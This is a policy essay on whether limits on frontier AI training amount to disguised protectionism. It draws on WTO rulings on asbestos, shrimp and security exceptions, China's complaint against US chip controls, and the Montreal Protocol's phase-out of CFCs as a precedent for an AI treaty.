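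The EU can answer a charge of disguised protection by pointing to the text of the Act, which covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The preamble calls for non-discriminatory application, and the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is the same for every nationality. Of the twelve developers that Epoch AI found above it in mid-2025, seven were American and one, Mistral, was European. If each bore the same cost, the Americans would pay 58% of the total because they made up 58% of the group. Exempting Mistral would make the rule discriminatory, but would raise the American share only to 64%.

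The history of the threshold supports the American charge of protectionism more than the Act's text does. When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the models thought to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP were all American, among them OpenAI's GPT-4. France, Germany and Italy had just proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for such models, which would have suited Mistral. But Mistral crossed the threshold the following year, and in July 2025 it joined Airbus, ASML and other European companies in asking the EU to delay the Act's main duties by two years. Companies seldom ask to delay rules that protect them, so while the Act may well be too burdensome, it does little to protect European developers. That judgement would change if the EU raised the threshold to just above Mistral's largest model.

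### Whether a cap would fix today's ranking

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published at Oxford, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) discuss "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent and industry but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. They argue that these countries must choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese systems, they may lose access, have their data copied or face worse terms of trade, but if they limit their use of those systems, they fall behind in productivity and military strength. The memo urges bridge powers to pool their chips, researchers and data soon, because latecomers risk "lasting strategic weakness". Owning a frontier model would also let them help make international rules.

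The memo shows why a bridge power might fear a compute cap, although it does not discuss one. By accepting a cap, the country would be promising never to build the AI that could end its dependence. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is an unhappy precedent, since it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967.

Yet the memo's own figures suggest that an equal cap could help latecomers. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the largest training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025, for Grok 4, to $6.6 billion in 2028. A cap at Grok 4's level of compute would stop that rise and make the leaders wait while others caught up, and better chips would make a run of that size cheaper every year. By the memo's count, the G7 countries other than the United States have 79,000 H100 equivalents. If they could use all of them for one run at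 half utilisation, they could match Grok 4's training compute in about five months.

Other treaty terms could lock in the ranking much more firmly. MIRI's draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using existing models. The owner of Grok 4 could keep selling a model trained with 500 times the permitted compute, and nobody else could train its equal. The draft also restricts research into better training methods. That restriction would hurt bridge powers most, because the memo wants them to bet on new methods where they cannot match the leaders' scale. By the memo's count, the United States has nearly 14 times as many chips as the rest of the G7, so it could still run far more AI.

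Negotiators could address the objection by limiting the use of old models above the cap, or by requiring their owners to share them. Either would make the treaty fairer to latecomers and considerably widen its economic reach.

### What trade law requires

Trade lawyers have had to distinguish safety measures from protectionism for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main agreement on goods in the World Trade Organization (WTO), generally forbids members to ban imports or exports, to favour one member over another, or to treat foreign goods worse than domestic ones. Article XX lists exceptions, including one for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" and one for the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. A government that relies on an exception must prove that it applies, according to the WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*,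 a guide to the article's history and early cases.

A health measure must first pass a necessity test. It fails if the government could reasonably have achieved the protection it wanted with a measure that restricted trade less. In 1990 a panel of trade judges applied this test to Thailand's ban on imported cigarettes. The panel accepted that smoking was a serious danger and that governments may put health before trade. But Thailand's state monopoly kept selling cigarettes, and the panel thought the government could discourage smoking with labels and advertising bans that did not single out imports.

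A measure that passes must also satisfy the article's opening clause. The government may not use it to discriminate in an "arbitrary or unjustifiable" way between countries in the same situation, or as a "disguised restriction on international trade". The first American draft, in 1946, had no such condition. The Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg complained that governments often misused health rules for "indirect protection", and Britain proposed wording close to the present text.

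Judges have found it hard to define a disguised restriction. In 1979 the United States banned Canadian tuna after Canada seized American fishing boats. A panel felt the ban was not a disguised restriction, noting that the United States had openly announced it as a trade measure. Canada replied that a public announcement alone should not be enough to rule out disguise. Later judges paid more attention to how a government applied a measure than to how the government described it.

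Article XXI is a separate exception for security. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests when the action concerns nuclear materials, supplies for armed forces, or a war or other emergency in international relations. It has no opening clause against disguised restrictions.

### Asbestos, shrimp and Ukrainian freight

France banned asbestos in 1997, and Canada, a large exporter, complained. Canada argued that France could have allowed "controlled use", in which workers follow strict rules for handling the material. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals of panel rulings, upheld the ban. Each member may choose its own level of protection, and France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease. Controlled use would have left some risk, especially for builders and people doing repairs at home, so it was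 not a real alternative. France did not have to put a number on the danger, and it could also have relied in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

These principles would help a government defend a compute cap. Its critics would say that developers can test dangerous models and add safeguards, which is the AI version of controlled use. The government could reply that safeguards leave some risk, as OpenAI's tests of Astra showed. It also would not matter that economists have had to invent their figures for the risk of extinction. But a panel would still have to find that the risk exists, and a government that fears losing control of AI has much less evidence than there was for asbestos. All four of the asbestos panel's experts agreed that it was dangerous, and international health bodies had recognised since 1977 that it causes cancer.

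The Appellate Body also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate health measures from commercial ones. A measure that affects trade has a commercial effect by definition, and a government may be able to protect health only by regulating commerce. On this view, a training limit's benefit to some companies is by itself very weak evidence of disguised protection.

In the shrimp case, the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to use a device that lets sea turtles escape from nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's appeals judges accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but ruled against the United States under the opening clause because of how it had applied the ban. American officials insisted that other countries adopt essentially the same programme, whatever the conditions in their waters, and turned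 away shrimp caught with the right device if the country had no certificate. The United States had also negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas, but had made no serious attempt to reach one with the four complainants before the ban took effect. According to the WTO's introduction to its work, the United States had also given countries in the western hemisphere, mainly in the Caribbean, financial help and more time to adapt.

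The United States kept the ban but began to accept comparably effective programmes and opened talks with the Asian countries. Malaysia complained again because no agreement had followed. According to the trade policy institute IATP, Malaysia argued that any government could now offer to negotiate on its own terms, wait for the talks to fail and then impose those terms anyway. In October 2001 the Appellate Body rejected this argument and found the revised measure fully consistent with WTO rules, according to Business Standard's *Ban On Vessels Without Turtle Excluder Devices Allowed*. Serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate were enough, since otherwise any country could block a measure by refusing to sign an agreement.

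Malaysia's objection had some merit, and it applies to AI too. A few powerful states could draft a training treaty, invite every country to join and then cut off chip supplies to those that declined. The 2001 ruling would give them some legal defense, but only if they had negotiated seriously and accepted other ways of achieving the same level of safety.

The third case tested the security exception. From 2016, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia answered that each member decides for itself what its security requires, so a panel could not review the matter. The United States, an observer with a right to speak, supported this reading.

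The panel disagreed in 2019. It held that judges can decide whether an emergency in international relations exists, and that ordinary political or economic differences between members are not enough. A government may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The measure must also be a plausible way to protect the interests the government names. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the government has to explain those interests. Russia still won, because it had been in conflict with Ukraine since 2014 and its restrictions were plausibly linked to that conflict.

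### China's complaint against the chip controls

On December 12, 2022, two months after the first American chip controls, China began a WTO case against them. The complaint covers advanced chips, supercomputer parts, chipmaking equipment, and related services and technology, according to the US trade representative's office. China accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far, Kanth (2022) reports in *Trade*. Its commerce ministry also said the controls threatened the stability of global supply chains, according to *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

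A WTO case begins with consultations between the two governments, and if those fail, the complainant can ask for a panel. Taiwan asked to join the consultations, pointing out that its companies earned 26% of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. Pagán (2023), the American ambassador to the WTO, accepted the request in a letter and added that national security issues are "not susceptible to review" in WTO disputes. The WTO's annual report for 2023 listed the case as still in consultations, and China does not appear to have asked for a panel since.

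If a panel did hear the case, the United States would probably rely on the part of Article XXI about goods that directly or indirectly supply armed forces. The 2019 ruling did not interpret that part, but the original controls would do fairly well under a similar plausibility test, since the chips also have military uses. The United States would have more trouble defending a restriction that it lifts in return for a share of the price.

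### Why trade courts will not settle these disputes

China may have seen little point in going further, because the WTO can no longer force a losing government to accept a ruling. The United States has blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. On November 24, 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Washington argues that the appeals judges created obligations members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples.

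A losing government can now legally avoid the consequences of a panel's report by appealing to a body that cannot act, as Pahis explains in *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (2024). The United States did this after panels ruled in December 2022 that the security exception did not cover its steel and aluminium tariffs. It also appealed a January 2026 report on its clean-energy tax credits, according to LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026). Some members, including China and the EU, have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. A day of talks on WTO reform at the March 2026 ministerial conference produced no meaningful outcome, as Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records.

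The rules also fit AI imperfectly. Chips are goods, but a model that customers reach over the internet is closer to a service. The WTO's agreement on services has general exceptions with the same kind of opening clause (Bartels, 2015), but it requires a government to treat foreign and domestic suppliers equally only in sectors where it has promised to. Most governments made those promises in the 1990s, and lawyers can argue about whether a promise on "computer services" covers a frontier model. A cap on training at home may not raise a trade question unless the government also keeps out foreign models or withholds chips.

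### Five questions for a training limit

The rulings remain useful to a legislator or treaty negotiator who has to judge a proposal without a court. They suggest five questions.

1. Does the measure bind its author? France gave up asbestos itself, while Thailand went on selling cigarettes.
2. Does it treat equal risks equally? The United States failed this test when it rejected shrimp caught with the right nets.
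3. Would a less restrictive measure do? The alternative has to give the same protection, so the answer depends on how much risk the government will accept.
4. Can others examine the evidence? Canada could challenge France's experts in front of a panel. Anthropic complained that the June 2026 order against it gave no specific details.
5. Does it end when the risk does? Article XX already requires this of one group of measures, those that deal with shortages, which governments must drop once the conditions behind them have ceased to exist.

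The table applies the questions to three simplified measures.

| Question | Equal compute cap | Licence for large developers | Chip ban aimed at one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds its author? | Yes, if it covers government and military training too | Yes, if domestic developers need the same licence | No |
| Treats equal risks equally? | Yes for new runs, but not if leaders keep old models above the cap | Only if officials apply one test to all, and it misses dangerous small developers | No, since a careful laboratory there gets nothing and a careless one elsewhere gets chips |
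| Is there a less restrictive measure? | Testing and safeguards, if some remaining risk is acceptable | Audits and disclosure, if officials need no power to refuse | Access in return for inspections, if inspectors can detect military use |
| Can others examine the evidence? | Partly, since they can check the compute but not how much is dangerous | Yes, if officials publish the tests and their reasons | Rarely, since much of it is secret |
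| Ends when the risk does? | Only if the treaty has an expiry date or regular reviews | Officials can approve safer models, but the system itself may stay | Only if the government states what would lift it |

The chip ban does worst, but that does not prove that the officials behind it were dishonest. A country that refuses to arm a rival has no reason to give up its own weapons, so a military measure will naturally fail the first two questions. The result does show that a government must justify such a ban on military grounds rather than as AI safety, unless it also offers access in return for inspections, as Belfield proposes.

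For a licence, the answers depend less on the law than on the officials who apply it. The judges in the shrimp case warned that a government can arbitrarily apply a measure that looks fair. The June 2026 order against Anthropic could be called arbitrary because it was issued under a general export law without a published test. A law that required the same test for every large developer would do much better on the second and fourth questions, even if it gave officials just as much power.

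In principle, the equal cap seems the easiest to defend as a safety measure, but the provisions around it are weaker. MIRI's draft would bind the United States and China as well as everyone else, but it would give those two countries a veto over exemptions. Its ban on selling ordinary phone and laptop processors to non-members would probably fail the third question, because Belfield's narrower version would withhold only the most advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues could answer that any unmonitored computing power is dangerous, but they would need evidence that this is true of phones.

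The answers can also change while a rule stays the same. France could reject controlled use because nobody had shown that it worked. A government can now say much the same about safeguards for the most capable models. If developers learned to make those safeguards reliable, a less restrictive measure would exist, and a government that kept its cap would need another reason for it.

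## The Montreal Protocol: a treaty on a few chemicals that changed an industry

Governments have once before phased out a few products that many industries relied on, despite suspicions that the rule favoured some producers. The products were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap, non-toxic chemicals that companies used for cooling, cleaning and making foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. Some CFCs last more than a century in the air, so one country's emissions harm every other country for generations.

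In September 1987, 24 countries signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), and every member of the United Nations has since joined. It originally covered eight substances, as narrow a scope as supporters of an AI treaty could want.

### How the treaty works

The list contained five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals that put out fires. The treaty limited both production and consumption, which it defined as

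consumption = production + imports − exports.

Governments limited the total for each group of chemicals rather than each chemical separately. To calculate the total, they multiplied each kilogram by its power to destroy ozone, compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. Halon 1301, for example, has a weight of 10. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so a country that gave up 10 tonnes of CFC-11 could produce 12.5 tonnes of CFC-113 instead. Each country could therefore start with whichever uses were cheapest to give up.

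The first cuts were moderate, and later meetings made them much stricter.

| Meeting | Main steps for industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, cut them by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998; freeze halons from about 1992 |
| London, 1990 | End CFC production by 2000; add more CFCs and two solvents |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996 and halons by 1994; add methyl bromide, a pesticide, and HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs |
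| Montreal, 1997 | End methyl bromide by 2005 |
| Kigali, 2016 | Add HFCs, the next substitutes, and cut them by 85% by 2036 |

The parties review the rules at least every four years with help from expert panels. They can speed up cuts in listed substances by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, but adding a new substance requires an amendment. As LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. A state that joined in 1987 therefore gave up some control over the pace of cuts, but no majority could force it to accept limits on a new chemical. The list has grown to nearly 100 substances through such amendments.

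Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay each step by ten years. Other countries could produce up to 10% more than their limits, partly to supply developing countries and give them less reason to build their own CFC factories. Developing countries were still dissatisfied, pointing out that industrial countries used more than 80% of all CFCs and that a few Western companies would own the new chemicals. In London the industrial countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching and has since received more than $4 billion, but they refused to make companies license their technology.

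The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's text on trade, required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990. A ban on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, followed. The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, which would have covered much of the world's electronics. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Non-members that complied with the treaty's limits could escape the bans. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) points out that by the early 1990s the treaty covered so much of the world economy that staying outside had become expensive.

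Even after the phase-out, governments could ask for exemptions for essential uses. The use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and there had to be no acceptable alternative. Asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to deliver the medicine, qualified for years.

### What eight chemicals touched

Seven companies made the listed chemicals in the United States, according to a rule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in the Federal Register (1987) three months after the signing. About 10,000 companies bought from them directly. The agency's 1985 figures, weighted by harm to ozone, show where the chemicals went.

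| American use, 1985 | Million kg, weighted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 96.0 | 30% |
| Foams for insulation, packaging and furniture | 92.7 | 29% |
| Solvents, mainly for electronics and metal parts | 54.8 | 17% |
| Fire extinguishers | 43.4 | 14% |
| Aerosols | 11.6 | 4% |
| Other | 22.0 | 7% |

Car air conditioners alone used about a quarter of all CFCs. Aerosols had once used more than half, but the United States had banned most of them in 1978. American industry valued the equipment that depended on CFCs at about $135 billion, and much of it would need servicing for years after CFC production ended.

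The EPA examined more than 650 ways of using less of the CFCs and halons, across 82 applications. Some were cheap. A factory making foam food packaging could switch to a less harmful chemical for $50,000 to $100,000, and many hospitals could sterilise equipment with a different gas mixture. Others were not yet available. The best replacement for the main refrigerant was five or six years from the market and would cost several times as much. The agency estimated that halving CFC use and freezing halon use would cost the United States $27 billion through 2075, or about half a per cent of one year's national output. Less than $2 billion of that would fall before 2000.

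The estimate was so low because CFCs were a small part of the cost of the products that used them. If a refrigerator held half a kilogram of refrigerant at $2 a kilogram, a tenfold rise in the refrigerant's price would add $9 to the cost of the refrigerator. The treaty therefore affected many industries but had little effect on the finances of most of them.

The expected benefits were far larger than the costs. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a White House Council of Economic Advisers memo from May 1987, four months before the signing, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people alive then or born by 2075. Moore valued these lives at about $1.3 trillion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. He estimated that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths. President Reagan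 overruled the cabinet members who opposed the treaty. The National Security Archive (2024) concludes from declassified papers that the economists' analysis helped decide the argument.

The EPA's own figure in December was more than $6 trillion, with a range from $29 billion to $340 trillion. Most of that spread came from assumptions about the value of a life and how much to discount deaths many decades away. Despite this uncertainty, the benefits still exceeded the costs. At a discount rate of 6% instead of 2%, the health benefits fell to $62 billion, but the costs also fell, to $5 billion.

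The EPA expected an American cut of 50% to bring benefits of about $2.9 trillion, at the same cost of $27 billion, even if no other country acted. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, treats this as a main reason for the treaty's success. The United States would gain from its own cuts whatever other countries did, so it could press for a treaty without fearing that a failure elsewhere would make its effort worthless.

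The phase-out went further and faster than the 1987 estimate assumed, but it cost less per kilogram. In 1988 the EPA estimated that halving CFC use would cost $3.55 per kilogram avoided. By 1993 it estimated that eliminating CFCs by 1996 would cost $2.45 per kilogram. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the worldwide cost at $235 billion from 1987 to 2060, or roughly $3 billion a year. These figures come from models, and critics dispute them. In *The High Cost of Cool*, Lieberman complained that Americans had accepted the phase-out knowing almost nothing about what they would pay to repair and replace their refrigerators and air conditioners. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* later denied that the treaty had achieved its goals at minimal cost. The institute campaigns against regulation, but it is right that owners of old equipment paid more than the average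 suggests.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont made about half of the CFCs produced in the United States and nearly a quarter of the world's, and it fought restrictions for more than a decade. In 1975 it warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 jobs, though it also promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols despite DuPont's opposition. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont and other US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban, while European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Around 1980, when the political pressure eased, DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

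In September 1986 it reversed its position and supported an international limit. European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes and that Washington was helping it take their markets. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) notes that Britain, home of the producer ICI, was much slower than the United States to accept limits.

The Europeans were partly right about the motive. Maxwell and Briscoe show that CFCs had become a poor business, with too many factories and prices that had not risen in real terms for more than ten years. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. If customers bought only a third as much at five times the price, sales revenue would rise by two thirds. But customers would not pay that price while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments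 to create the market. This is a clear example of a company gaining from a rule that raises its rivals' costs.

The suspicion of a secret breakthrough had less basis. DuPont had identified candidate chemicals by the late 1970s but had shelved the work and had nothing ready to sell. The treaty's terms did not especially favour American companies either. The United States had already stopped using CFCs in most aerosols, where they were easiest to replace, so a cut from 1986 levels forced it to start on harder uses. European countries could make much of their first cut by changing the propellant in their spray cans.

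DuPont's managers cited science as their reason. In 1986 two of the company's scientists found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. In his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, also describes scientists as central, along with diplomacy and public opinion. Yet the DuPont scientists recommended only a limit on growth, and nobody yet knew whether CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole that British researchers had reported in 1985.

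Fear of national rules explains the timing better. The environmental group NRDC had sued the EPA for failing to act, and the settlement set deadlines for a decision. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that American companies risked being the only ones barred from using CFCs unless a treaty bound their competitors too. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's environmental manager considered strict domestic rules inevitable unless industry acted first.

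In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains why governments joined the treaty and stayed in it. He stresses the large American gain from acting alone, the trade bans, and the payments to poor countries. His account is compatible with Maxwell and Briscoe's, which explains why the leading company did not obstruct the treaty. On this evidence, the threat of American regulation made DuPont change its position in 1986, and the prospect of profit made it choose a worldwide limit over fighting regulation again.

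Science mattered more in March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may be true, because the company had settled its commercial strategy two years earlier.

DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the extra profit that producers made as CFCs became scarce, and restricted HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand. Electronics companies, its most profitable remaining customers, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make boards that needed no cleaning, rather than wait for a new solvent.

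### Farmers, refrigerant makers and the later steps

Methyl bromide was harder to replace. Farmers injected it into the soil to kill pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and no single alternative worked as well everywhere. A grower who lost part of a crop bore the whole loss, while a refrigerator buyer just paid a few dollars more. The treaty therefore allowed "critical use" exemptions where a ban would cause significant market disruption and users had no technically and economically feasible alternative.

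Methyl bromide was due to be phased out in 2005, but for that year the United States obtained exemptions for about 9,500 tonnes, or 37% of what it had used in 1991. American growers kept requesting exemptions, and environmental groups accused the government of rewarding companies that had not tried to change. The exempted amounts shrank every year, to about 235 tonnes in 2016, the last year American farmers received any. Fumigation of traded goods against foreign pests remains exempt. The exemptions delayed the phase-out by more than ten years but kept the largest user in the treaty.

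The politics of the Kigali Amendment were different. HFCs, which replaced many CFCs, do not harm ozone, but some warm the climate thousands of times more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. By 2016 the leading American producers had newer refrigerants to sell. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours, a DuPont spinoff, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in these refrigerants and lobbied the EPA to promote them and to stave off greener alternatives.

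Companies with older products resisted. In 2015 the EPA banned some uses of HFCs under the ozone law, as JD Supra explains. Two HFC makers, Mexichem and Arkema, sued and largely won, while Chemours and its competitor Honeywell supported the agency. In December 2020 Congress passed a new law to phase down HFCs. The refrigeration industry's trade association had joined 35 other industry and environmental groups in asking for the cuts, according to Courthouse News. The Senate ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022.

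Resistance in these cases came from those who had no good replacement for the chemical or whose competitors owned the replacement. It did not depend on how many people used the chemical.

### How far the precedent fits AI

Several writers on AI governance cite the treaty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes banning large training runs outside a single international laboratory, points to the worldwide shift from CFCs to safer HFCs. It does not mention that governments later had to restrict HFCs too. In a forum post, alexbaxter1 likens AI chips to the chemicals the treaty controls and wants a treaty with a verifiable ceiling on training runs.

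Scher (2025) uses the precedent more cautiously in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty he was helping MIRI draft. He cites it to show that such a treaty would not be unprecedented, but warns that AI is a far larger industry, that its expected gains are greater, and that not everyone sees it as dangerous yet. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, draws on the example of nuclear weapons and leaves out ozone, although he co-wrote MAGIC. Maxwell and Briscoe rejected the ozone treaty as a model for climate policy because the costs of cutting carbon emissions would fall heavily on a few industries, an objection that also applies to AI.

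Manufacturers could give up CFCs and still sell refrigerators that kept food cold, which was what their customers wanted. Many AI customers want greater capability itself, so a developer that gives up larger training runs loses the product they would have bought, and existing models can replace only some of the lost value. The closest counterpart to an HFC would be a more expensive way to train equally capable models safely, which no company has yet. A company that owned such a method could profit from a ban on the alternatives, so it would have a reason to support one, as DuPont did, and its competitors would have a reason to suspect its motives, as the Europeans did.

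Production is concentrated in both industries. Fewer than six large companies dominated CFCs, and about a dozen developers had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher estimates that roughly three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. This concentration makes a limit easier to negotiate and inspect, but it does not make the producers agree to it. AI developers would lose their most promising product, whereas the chemical companies gained one.

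Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia's shares. Comparing sales with market value exaggerates the difference, but the gap in sales alone is still large. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product, or about $3 billion in today's money. Anthropic alone took in more than that in an average month of the third quarter of 2026. Its commitments to buy cloud computing come to about 1.6% of a year's American output. The EPA expected the whole CFC programme to cost a third of that share over nearly nine decades.

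Governments acted on ozone before they had proof, as supporters of AI limits often say. In its 1987 analysis, the EPA assumed that CFCs had nothing to do with the Antarctic hole, because the cause was still uncertain, and the law allowed it to act on harm that it could reasonably anticipate. But it had 13 years of research on a specific chemical mechanism, and six studies that linked each 1% loss of ozone to 4.8% to 7.6% more cases of common skin cancers. Economists could convert those figures into lives and dollars. Jones and Gan had no comparable data on the loss of control of an AI system, so they had to make up a figure for the risk or use someone else's guess.

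The ozone evidence also became clearer soon after governments signed, which let them tighten the treaty's modest initial limits. Governments could strengthen a weak AI treaty in the same way if research on dangerous systems produced results that rival governments accepted. This approach would fail if the first conclusive evidence were the catastrophe itself, as MIRI fears.

Members of the ozone treaty report what they make, import and export, and scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising when they should have been falling, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions dropped after the discovery. Air sampling can't detect a secret training run, and inspectors could also miss a small cluster. AI training would become a hundred times more productive every two years at Ho's tenfold annual rate,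 much faster than CFC factories improved.

**Military value.** Armed forces also used the listed chemicals. The American military was the main user of halon 1211, which it sprayed in fire training, and its soldering specifications encouraged suppliers to clean circuit boards with CFC-113. Both uses had alternatives, and no country expected a military advantage from keeping its CFCs. The United States and China each expect AI to affect the balance of power, so a government that suspects cheating on AI limits has much more to fear.

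The treaties would also differ in how they treat outsiders and how they end. Montreal threatened non-members with the loss of trade in the chemicals and some products. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft includes cyber and military operations against facilities that develop superintelligence, if sanctions and other measures fail. The ozone treaty did not need a way to lift its limits, because nobody wants CFCs back. Finke notes that most proposals to limit AI envisage an end, because a permanent limit would give up AI's benefits. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to agree on what to stop and when it would be safe to resume.

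The ozone treaty shows that a limit can affect dozens of industries and still win agreement from every government. Governments agreed because the cost to most users was small, the largest producers could sell the replacements, and the leading country gained even from acting alone. Gradual cuts gave industry time, exemptions kept reluctant users in the treaty, and trade bans and payments from a fund brought in countries with little interest in the problem. AI negotiators could copy the schedule, the exemptions, the trade bans and the fund, but a treaty cannot create a replacement for more capable models or an American government convinced that it would gain by stopping first.
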